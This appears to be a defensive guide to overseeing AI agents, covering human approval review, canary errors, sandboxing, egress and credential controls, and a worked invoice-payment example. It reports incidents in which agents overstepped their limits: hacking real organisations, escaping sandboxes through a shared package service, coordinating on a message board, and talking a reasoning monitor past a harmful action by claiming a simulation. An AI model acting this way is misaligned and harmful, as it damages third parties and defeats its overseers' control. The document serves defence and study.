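| What the reviewer saw | Bad requests approved | Good requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
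| The user's original instruction and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged around their combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

In the example's last version, the reviewer reads that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows and that approval would send it to the auditor. The statement links to the log events that support it.

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers the facts, and it is uncertain whether arranging them helped further. After adjustment, the last version reduced bad approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but the 95% interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. The analysis was exploratory, and normally far fewer than half of requests are bad.

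Bad invoices are about that common among those the invoice company's first check flags, however (182 of 378). If the company's reviewers performed like the volunteers, they would approve about 100 of the 182 bad invoices and reject about 16 of the 196 good ones when given the short description. With the last version, they would approve about 44 bad invoices and reject about 28 good ones. Stopping about 56 more bad invoices is worth delaying about 12 more payments.

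Approval requests that show only a command are especially hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) identifies such requests as a factor in 31 of 290 reports about agents' handling of files. For instance, a command to run a setup script looks routine but can run anything in the script. Anthropic expects most Claude Code users to understand shell commands because they are developers, but it doesn't expect this of the office workers who use Cowork, so it relies on fixed boundaries there instead.

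The request should describe the action in plain language and quote what the user originally authorised, so that the reviewer can compare the two. Yan's participants all saw plain descriptions of each action, including the amount, recipient or data involved, but those who reviewed every step still approved 40% of the overreaching actions.

The reviewer also needs the harness's record of where each value and file came from, rather than the agent's account. The volunteers' results don't show how much this record helps, because the third version added the history and the user's instruction together. A test of the software behind the last version gives some idea. The software detected 69 of 80 violations that depended on earlier steps, but only 48 when the researchers removed its record of which files came from which.

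Such a summary can also be wrong, and a mistake stated confidently could cause the automation bias the summary was meant to reduce. Hossain and colleagues therefore have the software return "unknown" when its records are incomplete, and recommend showing reviewers the gap. One sentence may also be too short for a complicated history. When violations depended on several linked steps, volunteers approved 7 of 30 bad requests with the summary and 7 of 30 with the log.

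Many of these violations don't need human review. When the researchers let the software block actions by itself, violations fell from 52 to 6 in 120 attacked runs with one small open model, and from 58 to 7 with another. Each model also completed four fewer of 120 legitimate tasks. The company could let such software block clear violations and send only the unknown cases to its reviewers.

### Binding approval to one action

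An approval should cover only the action the reviewer saw. If the agent can change the request afterwards, the review provides no protection. Hossain and colleagues cite work by Wang on "approval laundering", in which the action that runs differs from the one the person approved. Their own design checks the request again if its details change after the review.

The invoice company can check that a payment matches the approved request by using a fingerprint, a short code calculated from the supplier, account, amount, order number and invoice file. The fingerprint has to cover the file's contents as well as its name, or the agent could replace the contents after the review without changing the fingerprint. The payment service calculates the fingerprint when it displays the request and stores it with the approval. Before paying, it calculates the fingerprint again and refuses the payment if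 the two differ. The approval should also expire and work only once.

This also prevents an old approval from justifying a new action. Anthropic found that its classifier sometimes allowed an action because the user had approved a similar one earlier. A clerk could easily make the same mistake with a familiar supplier.

Binding is a deterministic control, so a tester can check it without a user study by changing one digit of a payment after approval and confirming that the payment stops. A user study is still needed to test the wording of a request.

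### Choosing who reviews

The person who approves an agent's action should not benefit from it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) recommends this separation because a reviewer who gains from an approval has a reason not to intervene. In most agent products, the user who wants the task finished also approves its steps.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* is a position paper that draws on earlier research, and none of the user studies described here tested separation directly. The studies contain hints that people check an action less carefully when they want its result. Yan's participants most readily approved the action that seemed most helpful. One person in the first Magentic-UI study noticed that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website but decided to trust it anyway.

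At the invoice company, the manager who ordered the office chairs wants the supplier paid so that the next delivery arrives on time. Someone in finance should therefore approve the payment, and the company should not reward that person for the number of invoices cleared. Finance staff do not know whether the chairs arrived, so the manager can confirm the delivery without being able to approve the payment.

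Mitchell and colleagues also suggest that reviewers record their own answer before they see the system's, so that its answer does not anchor theirs. For a disputed total, the reviewer would read the scanned invoice and enter the amount before the screen showed the agent's figure. They recommend regular practice without AI too, because people who only supervise a task gradually lose the skill to judge it. In 1983, Bainbridge described this problem as an irony of automation, in which operators become less prepared to intervene in a failure as the system does more of the work. The company's reviewers could process a few invoices by hand each week.

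### Planting known errors

Nobody notices that a reviewer has missed a bad case until the damage appears, so misses cannot be counted during ordinary work. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors, called canaries, in the material people review. The dangerous commands in Anthropic's test and the silent defects in the Python tasks were both canaries.

The invoice company could include 20 deliberately faulty invoices in the 500 its reviewers examine each month, using 4% of their capacity. The payment service must have a list of these invoices so that it never pays them. If the reviewers caught 17, the measured catch rate would be 85%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 64% to 95%. After three months at the same rate, with 51 of 60 caught, the range would narrow to about 74–92%.

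The planted invoices should cover every kind of failure the reviewers are supposed to catch, and the company should keep a separate count for each. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, people fixed between 8% and 75% of silent defects, depending on the task. A high score on misread totals would be weak evidence that reviewers also catch crafted invoices.

Telling reviewers how they did may help them improve. The programmers saw their results after three tasks, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second. Their checks were better targeted and they recognised more of the defects, though they did not check more often. Some of the gain may have come from practice. Their confidence was no better calibrated than before.

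Seeing one obvious error does not keep people alert for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second group contained six people, so the size of the drop is uncertain. The result is still a reason to spread planted errors across the month instead of saving them for an annual audit.

Between tests with planted errors, the company can watch for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same. In the Python study, time on task predicted success much better than confidence did, while eye movements and heart measurements were unreliable. The memory reviewers showed that a fast review isn't necessarily careless, so it is best to compare each person's times with their usual times on similar cases.

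Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of monitoring is also workplace surveillance. If reviewers' pay depended on finding the planted invoices, they would learn to recognise them, and the test would lose much of its value. Mitchell and colleagues propose responding to a missed canary, or planted invoice, with a break, a change of task or retraining. If misses cluster late in the day, the company is probably sending its reviewers too many cases. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats this as a problem of allocating limited attention.

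## Isolating the agent from what it could damage

Isolation limits what an agent can reach, and therefore what a bad action can damage if it gets past the checks and the reviewers. Each barrier closes some routes and leaves others open. Stronger barriers also tend to slow the agent down, prevent some useful work or hide its activity from the people responsible for it.

### Operating-system sandboxes

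A program opens files and network connections through system calls, which are requests to the kernel, the core of the operating system. The lightest sandboxes make the kernel refuse some of these requests. Claude Code uses two such mechanisms, Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux. Anthropic's *Sandboxing* explains that a sandboxed command can by default change files only in the user's working folder, and can connect only to approved websites. Any program the command starts inherits both limits.

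Restricting only file access or only network access gives little protection. An agent with open network access could send out private keys it found on the disk, and an agent with full file access could alter the system to give itself network access.

The default settings still leave gaps. A sandboxed command can read nearly the whole computer unless someone lists folders to deny. The sandbox covers only shell commands, so Claude's built-in file tools rely on the permission system. If the sandbox cannot start, Claude Code shows a warning and runs commands without it. When a command fails because of the sandbox, Claude may ask the user for permission to run it outside the sandbox. Administrators can turn off both fallbacks and should do so for any agent that runs unattended.

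These sandboxes add little delay. *Sandlock* (2026), a design for Linux, sets a target startup time of under 10 milliseconds because an agent may run a script that takes only 50. The main weakness is that the agent's programs share a kernel with everything else on the machine. One exploitable flaw in the part of the kernel they can use may be enough to take over the computer.

### Containers with a filtered kernel interface

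A container gives a program its own view of files and processes, but an ordinary container shares the host's kernel. gVisor, an open-source project, puts a second kernel between the container and the host's kernel. It intercepts each system call from the container and handles it in its own code, making only a small set of requests to the host's kernel. When a program requests its process number, for example, gVisor looks it up in its own table without involving the host's kernel. The two kernels share no code, which gives them the kind of independence that defence in depth needs, and an attacker would have to exploit both to break out.

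The program can still use every file and connection that the container's settings allow. gVisor also offers little protection against attacks on the processor, or against a flaw in the software that launches containers, which could start a container without gVisor. gVisor's *Security Model* warns that a sandbox is "not a substitute for a secure architecture".

According to gVisor's *Production guide*, gVisor slows databases and programs that handle heavy network traffic but hardly affects pure computation. Agents usually spend most of their time waiting for the model. *Caging the Agents* (2026) describes a healthcare deployment in which gVisor added 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new connection, while the model took 500 to 3,000 milliseconds to answer. Sequential file reads took about 20–40% longer, but this did not noticeably delay the agents. Compatibility is a bigger drawback for some companies,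 because software that needs a kernel feature gVisor lacks will not run.

### Virtual machines

A virtual machine runs a complete operating system, with its own kernel, on simulated hardware. A program called the hypervisor controls what passes between the virtual machine and the host. gVisor's developers call virtual machines the gold standard of isolation, but add that each one reserves memory and has to boot a full kernel. They also caution that a virtual machine is not necessarily safer, since the code that simulates its hardware can have flaws.

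A common complaint about sandboxes is that they start slowly. In *Readie*, Sivaraman, Li and colleagues (2026) shortened the delay by preparing a set of small snapshots of running sandboxes, each with the software that some of the agents' code would need. Compared with existing approaches that used the same storage, this cut start-up time by a factor of 3 to 22 and total running time by a factor of 1.3 to 3.3.

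Usability also varies. *SideKernel* (2026) tested 23 capabilities on five sandboxes that run coding agents in microVMs, which are slimmed-down virtual machines, and none supported all of them. Two products passed 19 tests and three passed 12. One of the top two was the study's own product, so the ranking deserves some caution.

An even stronger arrangement puts the agent in one protected virtual machine and its supervisor in another, so an agent that takes over its own machine still cannot change the supervisor's rules or erase its logs. In *Airlock*, Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues (2026) built a prototype and measured the delay. The agent's local tool calls took 23% longer, but whole tasks took only 7% longer, because waiting for the model took up more than 70% of the time. Recording the agent's operations in an outside ledger added another 4%. Delays this small are seldom a good reason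 to choose a weaker barrier.

### File-mount modes

An agent in a container or virtual machine can access only the folders that someone has mounted, meaning made available inside it. Claude Cowork can mount a folder as read-only, read-write, or read-write without deletion. The agent can't change files in a read-only folder, but it can read all of them and could leak their contents. The no-delete mode keeps a confused agent from deleting a file, although a bad edit could presumably still ruin the contents.

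The safest access mode is the narrowest one that lets the agent finish its work. For example, an agent that extracts figures from documents needs only read access to them, and it can write its results to an empty folder. Folders can contain links to files elsewhere, so the system must find each link's real destination before deciding whether to allow access.

### Egress control

An egress control usually starts by blocking every outside connection, then allows the few that the agent needs. Blocking by numeric address works badly because, as *AgentBouncer* (2026) points out, downloading a software package and sending stolen data to an attacker both appear to the kernel as an encrypted connection to some address. The usual solution is to block all direct connections and route traffic through a proxy, a program that relays requests and can identify which website each one is for. Code that an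 agent writes often needs no internet access. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a security framework for agents on the container platform Kubernetes, gives such code no outside access by default.

The company then has to decide how closely the proxy should inspect traffic. Claude Code's built-in proxy checks the name of the website but does not decrypt the traffic. A proxy that decrypts it can also check the page, the type of request and the content. To use one, the company has to install its own certificate in the sandbox and protect the proxy, because it reads all the agent's traffic.

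An agent can get data past even close inspection by disguising it in a request that looks permissible. *Names Are Not Objects* (2026) reports that the two attacks that still succeeded against its confinement system sent secrets through allowed channels. It recommends tracking where sensitive data flows, or making sure that no single sandbox has both the data and a way to send it out.

These limits make agents less useful. *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 coding agents on 89 tasks under three policies. The strictest policy allowed access to only 205 websites, made most of the file system read-only and removed administrator rights. Under it, every agent's success rate fell, by between 7.1 percentage points (Grok 4.5) and 18.3 (Claude Sonnet 5). Every agent's average cost also rose, by between 16% and 167%, with the largest increase for Grok 4.5.

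Seven of the tasks were impossible under the strictest policy. On the other 82, the average results were:

| Policy | Solved | Ran out of time | Wrong solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restrictions | 72.5% | 12.0% | 12.8% |
| No administrator rights | 66.9% | 14.5% | 15.5% |
| Strictest policy | 65.1% | 16.4% | 15.5% |

Blocked connections were the most common obstacle, affecting 500 runs, compared with 283 for missing privileges and 158 for protected files. But removing administrator rights caused most of the drop in the success rate. The website limits and the rest of the strictest policy lowered it by only another 1.8 points. Allowing fewer than 205 websites might well lower it more.

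The agents rarely gave up when blocked. They typically built a workaround, such as compiling a tool from source, which took time and money. Nearly all the harm occurred on 32 tasks whose standard solution broke the policy. Success barely changed on the other 50. A company can therefore predict much of the harm before it deploys an agent by running its known procedure under the planned limits and seeing where it fails.

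The limits can also be awkward to set up. *Distributing Security Controls Through Harness Engineering* reports that Claude Code lost its connection to the model until the testers also allowed a monitoring company's addresses. The testers could not get website filtering to work for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, because their proxy conflicted with its built-in one.

### Credentials held by a separate service

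Egress control does not stop an agent from misusing a stolen password on a website it is allowed to visit. A separate service can prevent the theft by holding the password and acting for the agent.

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes how this works when Claude Code runs in the cloud. The sandbox contains a limited credential that only Anthropic's proxy accepts. When the agent sends code to GitHub, the proxy checks the repository and branch before attaching the real GitHub token. *Who Grades the Agent?* (2026) describes a system for testing coding agents that handles the model provider's key the same way. Its relay forwards only requests to the model, because the provider's other features, such as web search and shared storage, would open more routes out of the sandbox.

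An agent that cannot copy a credential can still use it badly. If the proxy allows changes to one branch, the agent can send faulty code there. The service should therefore judge each request separately. In *AGENTCAP* (2026), a gate with fixed rules authorises every tool call, tracks a budget, and checks where the values in the request came from. An agent that delegates work to another cannot pass on more permission than it has.

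This protection requires the company to write and maintain a new program. All the agent's work stops if that program fails, and attackers have an obvious reason to target it.

### Anthropic's three arrangements

Anthropic combines these barriers differently in three products:

| | Code execution in claude.ai | Claude Code | Claude Cowork |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier | Temporary gVisor container on Anthropic's servers | Operating-system sandbox, with approvals | Virtual machine on the user's computer |
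| What the agent could damage | Files in that session | The user's project folder | The folders the user mounts |
| Delay | Starting a container | Very little | Booting a virtual machine |
| Does the user have to judge commands? | No | Yes | No |

The temporary container limits potential damage the most but is the least useful, since it has no lasting workspace and no access to the user's own files. Because the code runs on Anthropic's servers, the main danger is to those servers and to other customers.

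Claude Code needs access to a developer's computer to be useful. At first it asked for approval before every write, shell command and network connection. With the sandbox, it works freely inside the boundary and asks mainly when it needs to cross it. This cut permission prompts by 84% in Anthropic's internal use, a substantial benefit because people quickly stop reading prompts. However, the figure doesn't measure how much harm the sandbox prevented, and Anthropic's staff may not be typical users.

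Wiesen, an OpenAI engineer, recalls that Codex had no sandbox on Windows in September 2025, so users had to either approve nearly every command or let Codex run everything. OpenAI now combines a sandbox mode, which sets what Codex can technically do, with an approval policy, which sets when it must ask for approval.

Cowork's fixed boundary follows Anthropic's rule that isolation should be stronger where users are less able to judge what the agent is about to do. The rule makes sense for office workers but probably relies too heavily on experts. The coding testers in Anthropic's study blocked only about one in seven dangerous commands, so users who are able to read a command may not actually read it.

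In the first version, the whole agent ran inside the virtual machine, and Cowork became unusable when that machine failed to start. Anthropic moved the agent's main program outside, so that Claude can still respond and help fix the fault, and kept code execution inside. It also moved out the local tool servers, which were hard to audit in the virtual machine and sometimes needed to work with other programs on the computer. Administrators now have to vet those servers like any other software, because the virtual machine no longer contains them.

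### A year of running Azure SRE Agent

Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent investigates and repairs faults in cloud systems. Mehta and Agarwal (2026), in *If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment*, describe what their team learned from a year in production. Four incidents, none involving an attacker, led them to move control from the model to the runtime, the software and machines around it:

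| What the agent did | Microsoft's response |
|---|---|
| Obtained its own replacement when a GitHub token expired, with a researcher completing the login, and saved it | A separate service holds all credentials |
| Sent a test screenshot to a public text-recognition website, because it had no tool for reading images | The sandbox blocks outside connections by default |
| Found a customer's secret and saved it to memory, with a note never to use it | Software removes secrets from tool results before the model reads them (in an internal pilot) |
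| Shut down a virtual machine after three of five safety checks, because the logging service had failed and a similar case had once been safe | A person approves every change |

The original design kept the harness, the agent's code and the credentials on one machine, so the agent could read the program that was supposed to control it. In the new design, the model's reasoning runs in a trusted environment and its code runs in a microVM. The agent can freely install packages and start programs in the microVM, but the rules and credentials are elsewhere. Tools in the microVM receive a placeholder instead of a credential. A proxy replaces the placeholder with the real credential for a single tool call, destination and operation, after which the placeholder stops working.

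Approval still follows a coarse rule that lets the agent read freely, requires a person to approve every change, and blocks deletions. Microsoft is building a separate guard to assess each operation, its target and the evidence for it. The agent could then restart a test machine that has clearly stopped responding without a person's approval, but a person would have to approve the same command on a critical system. The engineers call this the least settled part of their design.

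The engineers report incidents but no rates, so readers cannot tell from their account how much safer the agent became. They also found gaps after the redesign. An action that the system blocked through one tool was still possible through another, and a tool server could expand what it did after approval without anyone noticing. Microsoft's documentation lists unrestricted network access as the default mode but recommends it only for short tests without sensitive data. Customers should check this setting, because those who never change it may not get the default block that the engineers describe.

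### Failures in Anthropic's own barriers

In the February 2026 staff phishing exercise, Claude followed the harmful prompt in 24 of 25 runs, and Anthropic observes that a human contractor would have done the same. Only limits on file access or outgoing connections could have protected the credentials.

Claude Code's default sandbox might not have provided either protection. It lets commands read most of the computer, and it asks the user about a new website instead of refusing. An employee who had already agreed to run the prompt might well have approved the connection. Administrators can choose a stricter setting that blocks unlisted websites without asking, which would have protected the deceived employee.

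After the exercise, staff shared the working prompt in an internal chat that some of the company's other agents could read. They then had to add a marker to the thread so they would notice if an agent picked up the prompt.

A malicious file made Cowork send a user's files to an attacker through Anthropic's own API, an approved address that Cowork cannot work without. Anthropic had viewed its allowlist as a list of safe destinations, but now treats each entry as granting access to every function behind that address. It fixed the problem by adding a second proxy that accepts only requests carrying the virtual machine's own session token.

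Anthropic found that standard components such as gVisor and the hypervisors held up across its products, while the parts it had written itself failed. It is plausible that this pattern is general, because attackers have had years to expose flaws in widely used software, and new code hasn't been tested that way. But one company's experience doesn't prove a general rule, and agents have escaped standard containers and virtual machines elsewhere. A company cannot avoid custom parts entirely, because only it knows which requests its agent should make. Anthropic, for example, had to use a second custom proxy to fix the first. Companies should therefore keep custom parts small and spend most of their review effort on them.

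### Keeping the agent visible

Isolating an agent in a virtual machine can also hide its activity from security staff. Many companies run monitoring software on every computer to detect suspicious behaviour. When their security teams evaluated Anthropic's Cowork, they found that this software could not monitor activity inside the virtual machine. Anthropic lets administrators collect event logs afterwards, but acknowledges that these do not replace live monitoring.

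Designers can regain some of the visibility lost through isolation by recording activity at the barrier. Microsoft's agent sends the customer a record of each outgoing call, including its address, duration and result. OpenAI uses Codex's logs to reconstruct what the user asked for and what the agent did. An AI system examines the logs first and passes its analysis to the security team, which tries to separate harmless mistakes from real threats. OpenAI also uses the logs to track how often the network sandbox blocks something, which helps it find rules that are too strict.

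Refused requests deserve particular attention because they may be the first sign of an agent testing its limits. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI, 2026), an industry group, recommends an alert for repeated refusals and for any attempt to change the sandbox's settings. It also recommends storing the logs where the agent cannot write to them. In *Sandboxing and AI*, a survey of the available products, the security engineer Kingscote (2026) expects the main difficulty to become processing millions of such signals quickly enough to act on them.

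### What an agent can reach and what it may do there

All these barriers control which files, websites and services the agent can reach, but not whether it uses an allowed service properly. CoSAI gives the example of an assistant running on Claude that cancelled a stranger's reservation while booking a gym class for its user. The assistant had legitimate access to the gym's booking system and never left a sandbox, so a stronger sandbox would not have helped. The booking system should have checked whose reservation the assistant was allowed to change.

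CoSAI therefore recommends tying each permission to the person the agent acts for, the action, the item it affects and the conditions. For example, an agent would get permission to "cancel this user's own bookings, before the class starts" rather than to "use the booking system", which specifies only some of these.

The first of the four matters most when several people share an agent. If the agent has one powerful identity, a junior employee can ask it to do something that only a manager may do. Microsoft prevents this by setting the agent's tools, memory and credentials according to who is asking. The environment can reduce that person's authority, but the agent can never increase it. The same restriction covers shared memory, since a junior employee could otherwise teach the agent something that later affects a manager's session.

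### Boundaries for the invoice agent

Strong isolation is practical for the invoice company. With 10,000 invoices a month, one arrives about every four minutes. If each invoice got a new gVisor container that took five seconds to start, startup would use about 14 hours of computer time a month, and nobody would be waiting for it. The container would have the invoice as a read-only file and no network access. The company would discard the container afterwards, so a crafted invoice could not leave anything behind for the next one.

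The harness runs outside the container and connects only to the model, the mailbox, the order system, the supplier records and the payment service. For each one, the company also has to define what the agent may do:

| What the agent can reach | What it may do there |
|---|---|
| Mailbox | Read the current invoice; send a fixed template to an address on file |
| Order system | Look up orders for the current supplier |
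| Supplier records | Propose a change, which takes effect only after an employee confirms it |
| Payment service | Request one payment for the current invoice |

The payment service enforces the last row. When an invoice arrives, the harness gives the service a permit for one payment and keeps the permit out of the model's context. The agent supplies a supplier number, an order number and an amount. The service checks that the order belongs to that supplier, that the supplier is on the approved list, and that the amount is within both the payment ceiling and the unpaid balance of the order. It takes the account number from the supplier record, so the agent cannot specify one. Then it pays with its own credentials and cancels the permit.

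These rules reduce the worst possible loss. An agent with the bank login could empty the company's account. With the payment service in between, it could at most pay out the balance of open orders, and only to known suppliers, from whom money is much easier to recover than from a fraudster. A daily limit on the number of payments would reduce the loss further. The company makes about 333 payments on an average day, so a limit of 500 would allow for busy days and still stop an agent that had started paying everything at once. A much lower limit would delay legitimate payments at the end of the month.

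The rules do little to stop the 20 ordinary errors and eight crafted invoices that pass the first check each month. A misread total below the order's balance looks like a valid request, as does an approved supplier's bill for goods that never arrived. In those cases, isolation only limits the loss to the balance of one order.

The payment service is also custom software, the kind that failed at Anthropic, so it should contain little beyond these rules. It should also alert staff whenever it refuses a request, because an agent that repeatedly tries to pay more than an order allows may be misreading a new invoice format, or someone may be manipulating it.

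## When infrastructure or isolation fails

The invoice company's rules protect it only while the sandbox, the payment service and the checks are working. Four things can go wrong: a barrier is open from the start, an agent breaks through one, a control goes offline, or an action does irreversible damage. Each has its own warning signs and needs its own first response. The best evidence on the first two comes from 2026, when AI developers disclosed that models had attacked real organisations during tests of their hacking skills.

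### A barrier that nobody closed

In July 2026, Anthropic searched 141,006 runs of its cybersecurity evaluations and found three incidents in which a Claude model had broken into a real organisation's systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that each model's exercise was to find a secret on a fictional company's network. The prompt described the exercise as a simulation with no internet access, but the environment, which belonged to the outside testing firm Irregular, had a live connection because Anthropic and Irregular had misunderstood each other.

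No check had confirmed that the environment was really offline. Anthropic says that testing every route to the internet beforehand and watching the logs live would have helped to reveal the problem sooner. It had no alarm for this failure, and the earliest of the three incidents dated from April, about three months before anyone noticed. Anthropic looked for such incidents only because OpenAI had disclosed a similar one on 21 July. It began the review and stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, identified the three incidents the next day, and notified Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July. The two organisations it managed to reach hadn't detected anything.

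The review also missed a fourth incident, because the AI agent that Anthropic used to search the transcripts left out a set of runs with internet access. The incident happened in January, and staff didn't find it until August. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. Raftari (2026) concludes in *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* that a clean audit is weak evidence unless the organisation can show that the audit covered everything.

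Checking a sample of transcripts would probably have failed too. The first three incidents occurred in only six of the 141,006 runs, so a random 10% sample would have had a 47% chance of including at least one of them. Testing the barrier directly is much easier. Before each run, a script inside the sandbox can try to reach several outside addresses, and the harness can keep the agent from starting if any attempt succeeds.

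The invoice company should run that test in every new container, because a setting that was right last month may have changed. Between tests, staff should watch for any successful connection from a container that should have none. Their first response should be to stop every agent that uses the same configuration, since the fault is probably in all of them. They should then save the logs, find out what the agents reached, replace any credentials the agents could have used and notify whoever was affected.

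### Anthropic's new checks and monitor

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) acknowledges that the company had relied largely on a single layer, the configuration of the environment. Anthropic now asks outside testers to verify isolation before every evaluation. By default, the sandbox may connect only to the model, and the keys for that connection stay outside the sandbox. Before a series of runs, testers should also have the model try to escape under close supervision, without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox. The model has instructions to stop and report if it escapes.

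Anthropic also changed how prompts should describe the limits. The instruction "You should not access the internet" still applies when the barrier fails, but the statement "You do not have internet access" becomes false, and a model that still believes that statement may mistake real systems for part of the exercise.

The other main addition is a monitor that works during the run. It looks for a model that is aggressively probing its environment, trying to escape, or unexpectedly online. When it flags an action, it blocks the action before the tool runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Auto mode usually lets a blocked agent look for another way to continue, but that is a poor response to an agent that has found a way out, because it may find another. The monitor would have had plenty of time to act in the four incidents, since each run involved about 10 to 34 hours of work.

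Anthropic tested several monitors on the recorded incidents. The new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour, and auto mode's classifiers would have blocked two of the first three incidents. A monitor that read the models' reasoning afterwards missed the incident that worried Anthropic most, in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public library. The model's reasoning included an argument that it was in a simulation, and the monitor accepted that argument. This supports auto mode's practice of hiding the agent's explanations from its classifier. The live monitors' success is weaker evidence, because Anthropic built them after the incidents and knew what they had to catch.

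A model's judgement is not a dependable backup when a barrier is missing. Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. After further analysis, it concluded that the models had also read the evidence selectively and had been willing to risk harm to finish a task. One model stopped when it realised its target was real, but in most reruns from earlier points it continued the attack. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time.

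Google's Gemini had a similar failure. Raftari, relying on press reports, writes that Gemini entered the systems of three real organisations in May 2026, during an evaluation by Irregular that had unintended internet access. Google says Gemini stopped in all three cases, but it had already gained access. Anthropic's four incidents also happened in environments from one partner, so a weakness at a single supplier can affect several customers at once.

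### A barrier that broke

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents were taking ExploitGym, a difficult hacking test, in sandboxes with no direct internet access. But they could reach a shared service that supplied software packages and had its own internet connection. Agents exploited previously unknown flaws in that service to get online, then looked for the test's answers on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

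The technical report from OpenAI gives this sequence:

| Date (2026) | Event | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through the package service | Around this time, an internal team sees some of the activity, but the evaluations continue |
| 27 June | A security tool detects scanning inside the research network | Responders trace it to an ExploitGym run; on-call staff advise that the run need not stop |
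| 4–5 July | Agents' traffic crashes the package service, and responders find that agents had administrator access | Staff take the service offline, revoke credentials and rebuild it |
| 7 July | Evaluations resume | |
| 8 July | Agents regain internet access | None |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | None |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces a security incident | OpenAI contacts it the next day, as a customer |
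| 19 July | A security tool flags unusual activity involving the package service | Staff investigate and begin stopping the evaluations |
| 20 July | Staff find evidence linking the agents to Hugging Face | OpenAI informs Hugging Face and blocks the evaluation |

Counting from 8 July, detection took 11 days. Counting from the first internet access in May, it took 54.

The June alert shows that detection alone is not enough. The responders worked out that agents were using the package service as a message board and as a route through the network, but the run continued. Eight days later, the leaders handling the crash did not know about the message board or understand its significance. Staff fixed the flaws they had found and restarted the evaluations, and agents were back online within two days of the rebuild.

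Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) likewise reports that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI says that, in hindsight, it should have responded sooner to some early signals. The evidence about May and June comes mainly from the company. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked the outside investigators, METR and Redwood Research, to examine only 7 to 13 July.

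According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company already had monitors that read models' reasoning but had not applied them to these evaluations. OpenAI estimates that the current version of the monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face.

OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity if they receive a severe alert and cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is false. On 27 June, the run had continued even though the alert was genuine. OpenAI is also building tools to halt every evaluation of a given type at once, and to end a run automatically if nobody answers the alert. It has removed the package service from this research environment and put high-risk code in virtual machines with two separate layers of network control.

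A company in this position should keep its agents stopped until it can explain the whole route they took, because fixing one vulnerability leaves the others open. It should also rebuild everything the agents could have changed. On 19 July, agents running a different OpenAI model regained administrator access using material that earlier agents had left behind.

Giving agents an acceptable way to stop should make such attempts less likely. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 were 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Anthropic now asks testers to confirm that a task is solvable before they set it. The invoice company cannot guarantee that every invoice has a matching order, so its agent needs to be able to hand an invoice to a person and have that count as finishing the job.

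### Separate sandboxes with a shared service

Sandboxing each agent does not isolate the agents from one another if they all use the same service. If one agent can leave text where another will read it, a problem can spread between them without either sandbox breaking. In *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, Green (2026) describes a case at OpenAI in which agents used a package service, their only permitted way out, as a message board and divided up the work. Green also cites OpenAI's evidence that models will pass on prompt injections that copy themselves, although nobody has yet seen one spread outside a test.

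Messages from other agents changed what OpenAI's agents were willing to do. One agent recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside its instructions and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as authorisation and continued. Some agents refused to take part. Testing the first agent alone might have shown only the hesitation. This fits Anderson's warning in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that safety properties often fail to carry over from single agents to groups.

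The first message board did not require a security flaw, because OpenAI had given the agents a shared login that let them write files to the package service. Read-only access would have prevented this message board, but agents found another way to leave messages after OpenAI removed the login. Raftari recommends examining any service that several runs can write to as carefully as an official channel between agents.

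The invoice company processes every invoice in a new container, but all the agents use the same supplier records. If an agent can explain a proposed change in a comment, and later agents can read pending proposals, an attacker could craft an invoice that makes one agent leave instructions for the next. The company can close this channel by letting agents submit but not read proposals, and by accepting only fixed fields such as an account number.

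### Doubts about ordinary virtual machines

Some security specialists doubt that a common virtual machine can contain the strongest models. In *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, Schneier (2026) writes "It won't work" and quotes a post by the security firm Trail of Bits about tests with OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber. The model escaped so often that the post's author considers an off-the-shelf virtual machine insufficient for an agent that skilled. Each extra feature, even a display, gives the agent more code to attack.

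Trail of Bits says it also tested the model against Firecracker, a minimal virtual machine designed for security, in a passage quoted by a reader under Schneier's post. The model crashed the computer but did not escape, although the author thinks it might have with more time. The recommended precautions are familiar: minimal access, logging, active monitoring, time limits and a fresh environment for each use.

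Anthropic's experience also suggests that standard barriers are still useful when properly configured. Anthropic searched recent internal evaluations that used its own sandbox tools and found no case of a model breaking the sandbox boundary to reach forbidden outside systems. It did find several misconfigurations that models had exploited, but none led to damage outside the sandbox.

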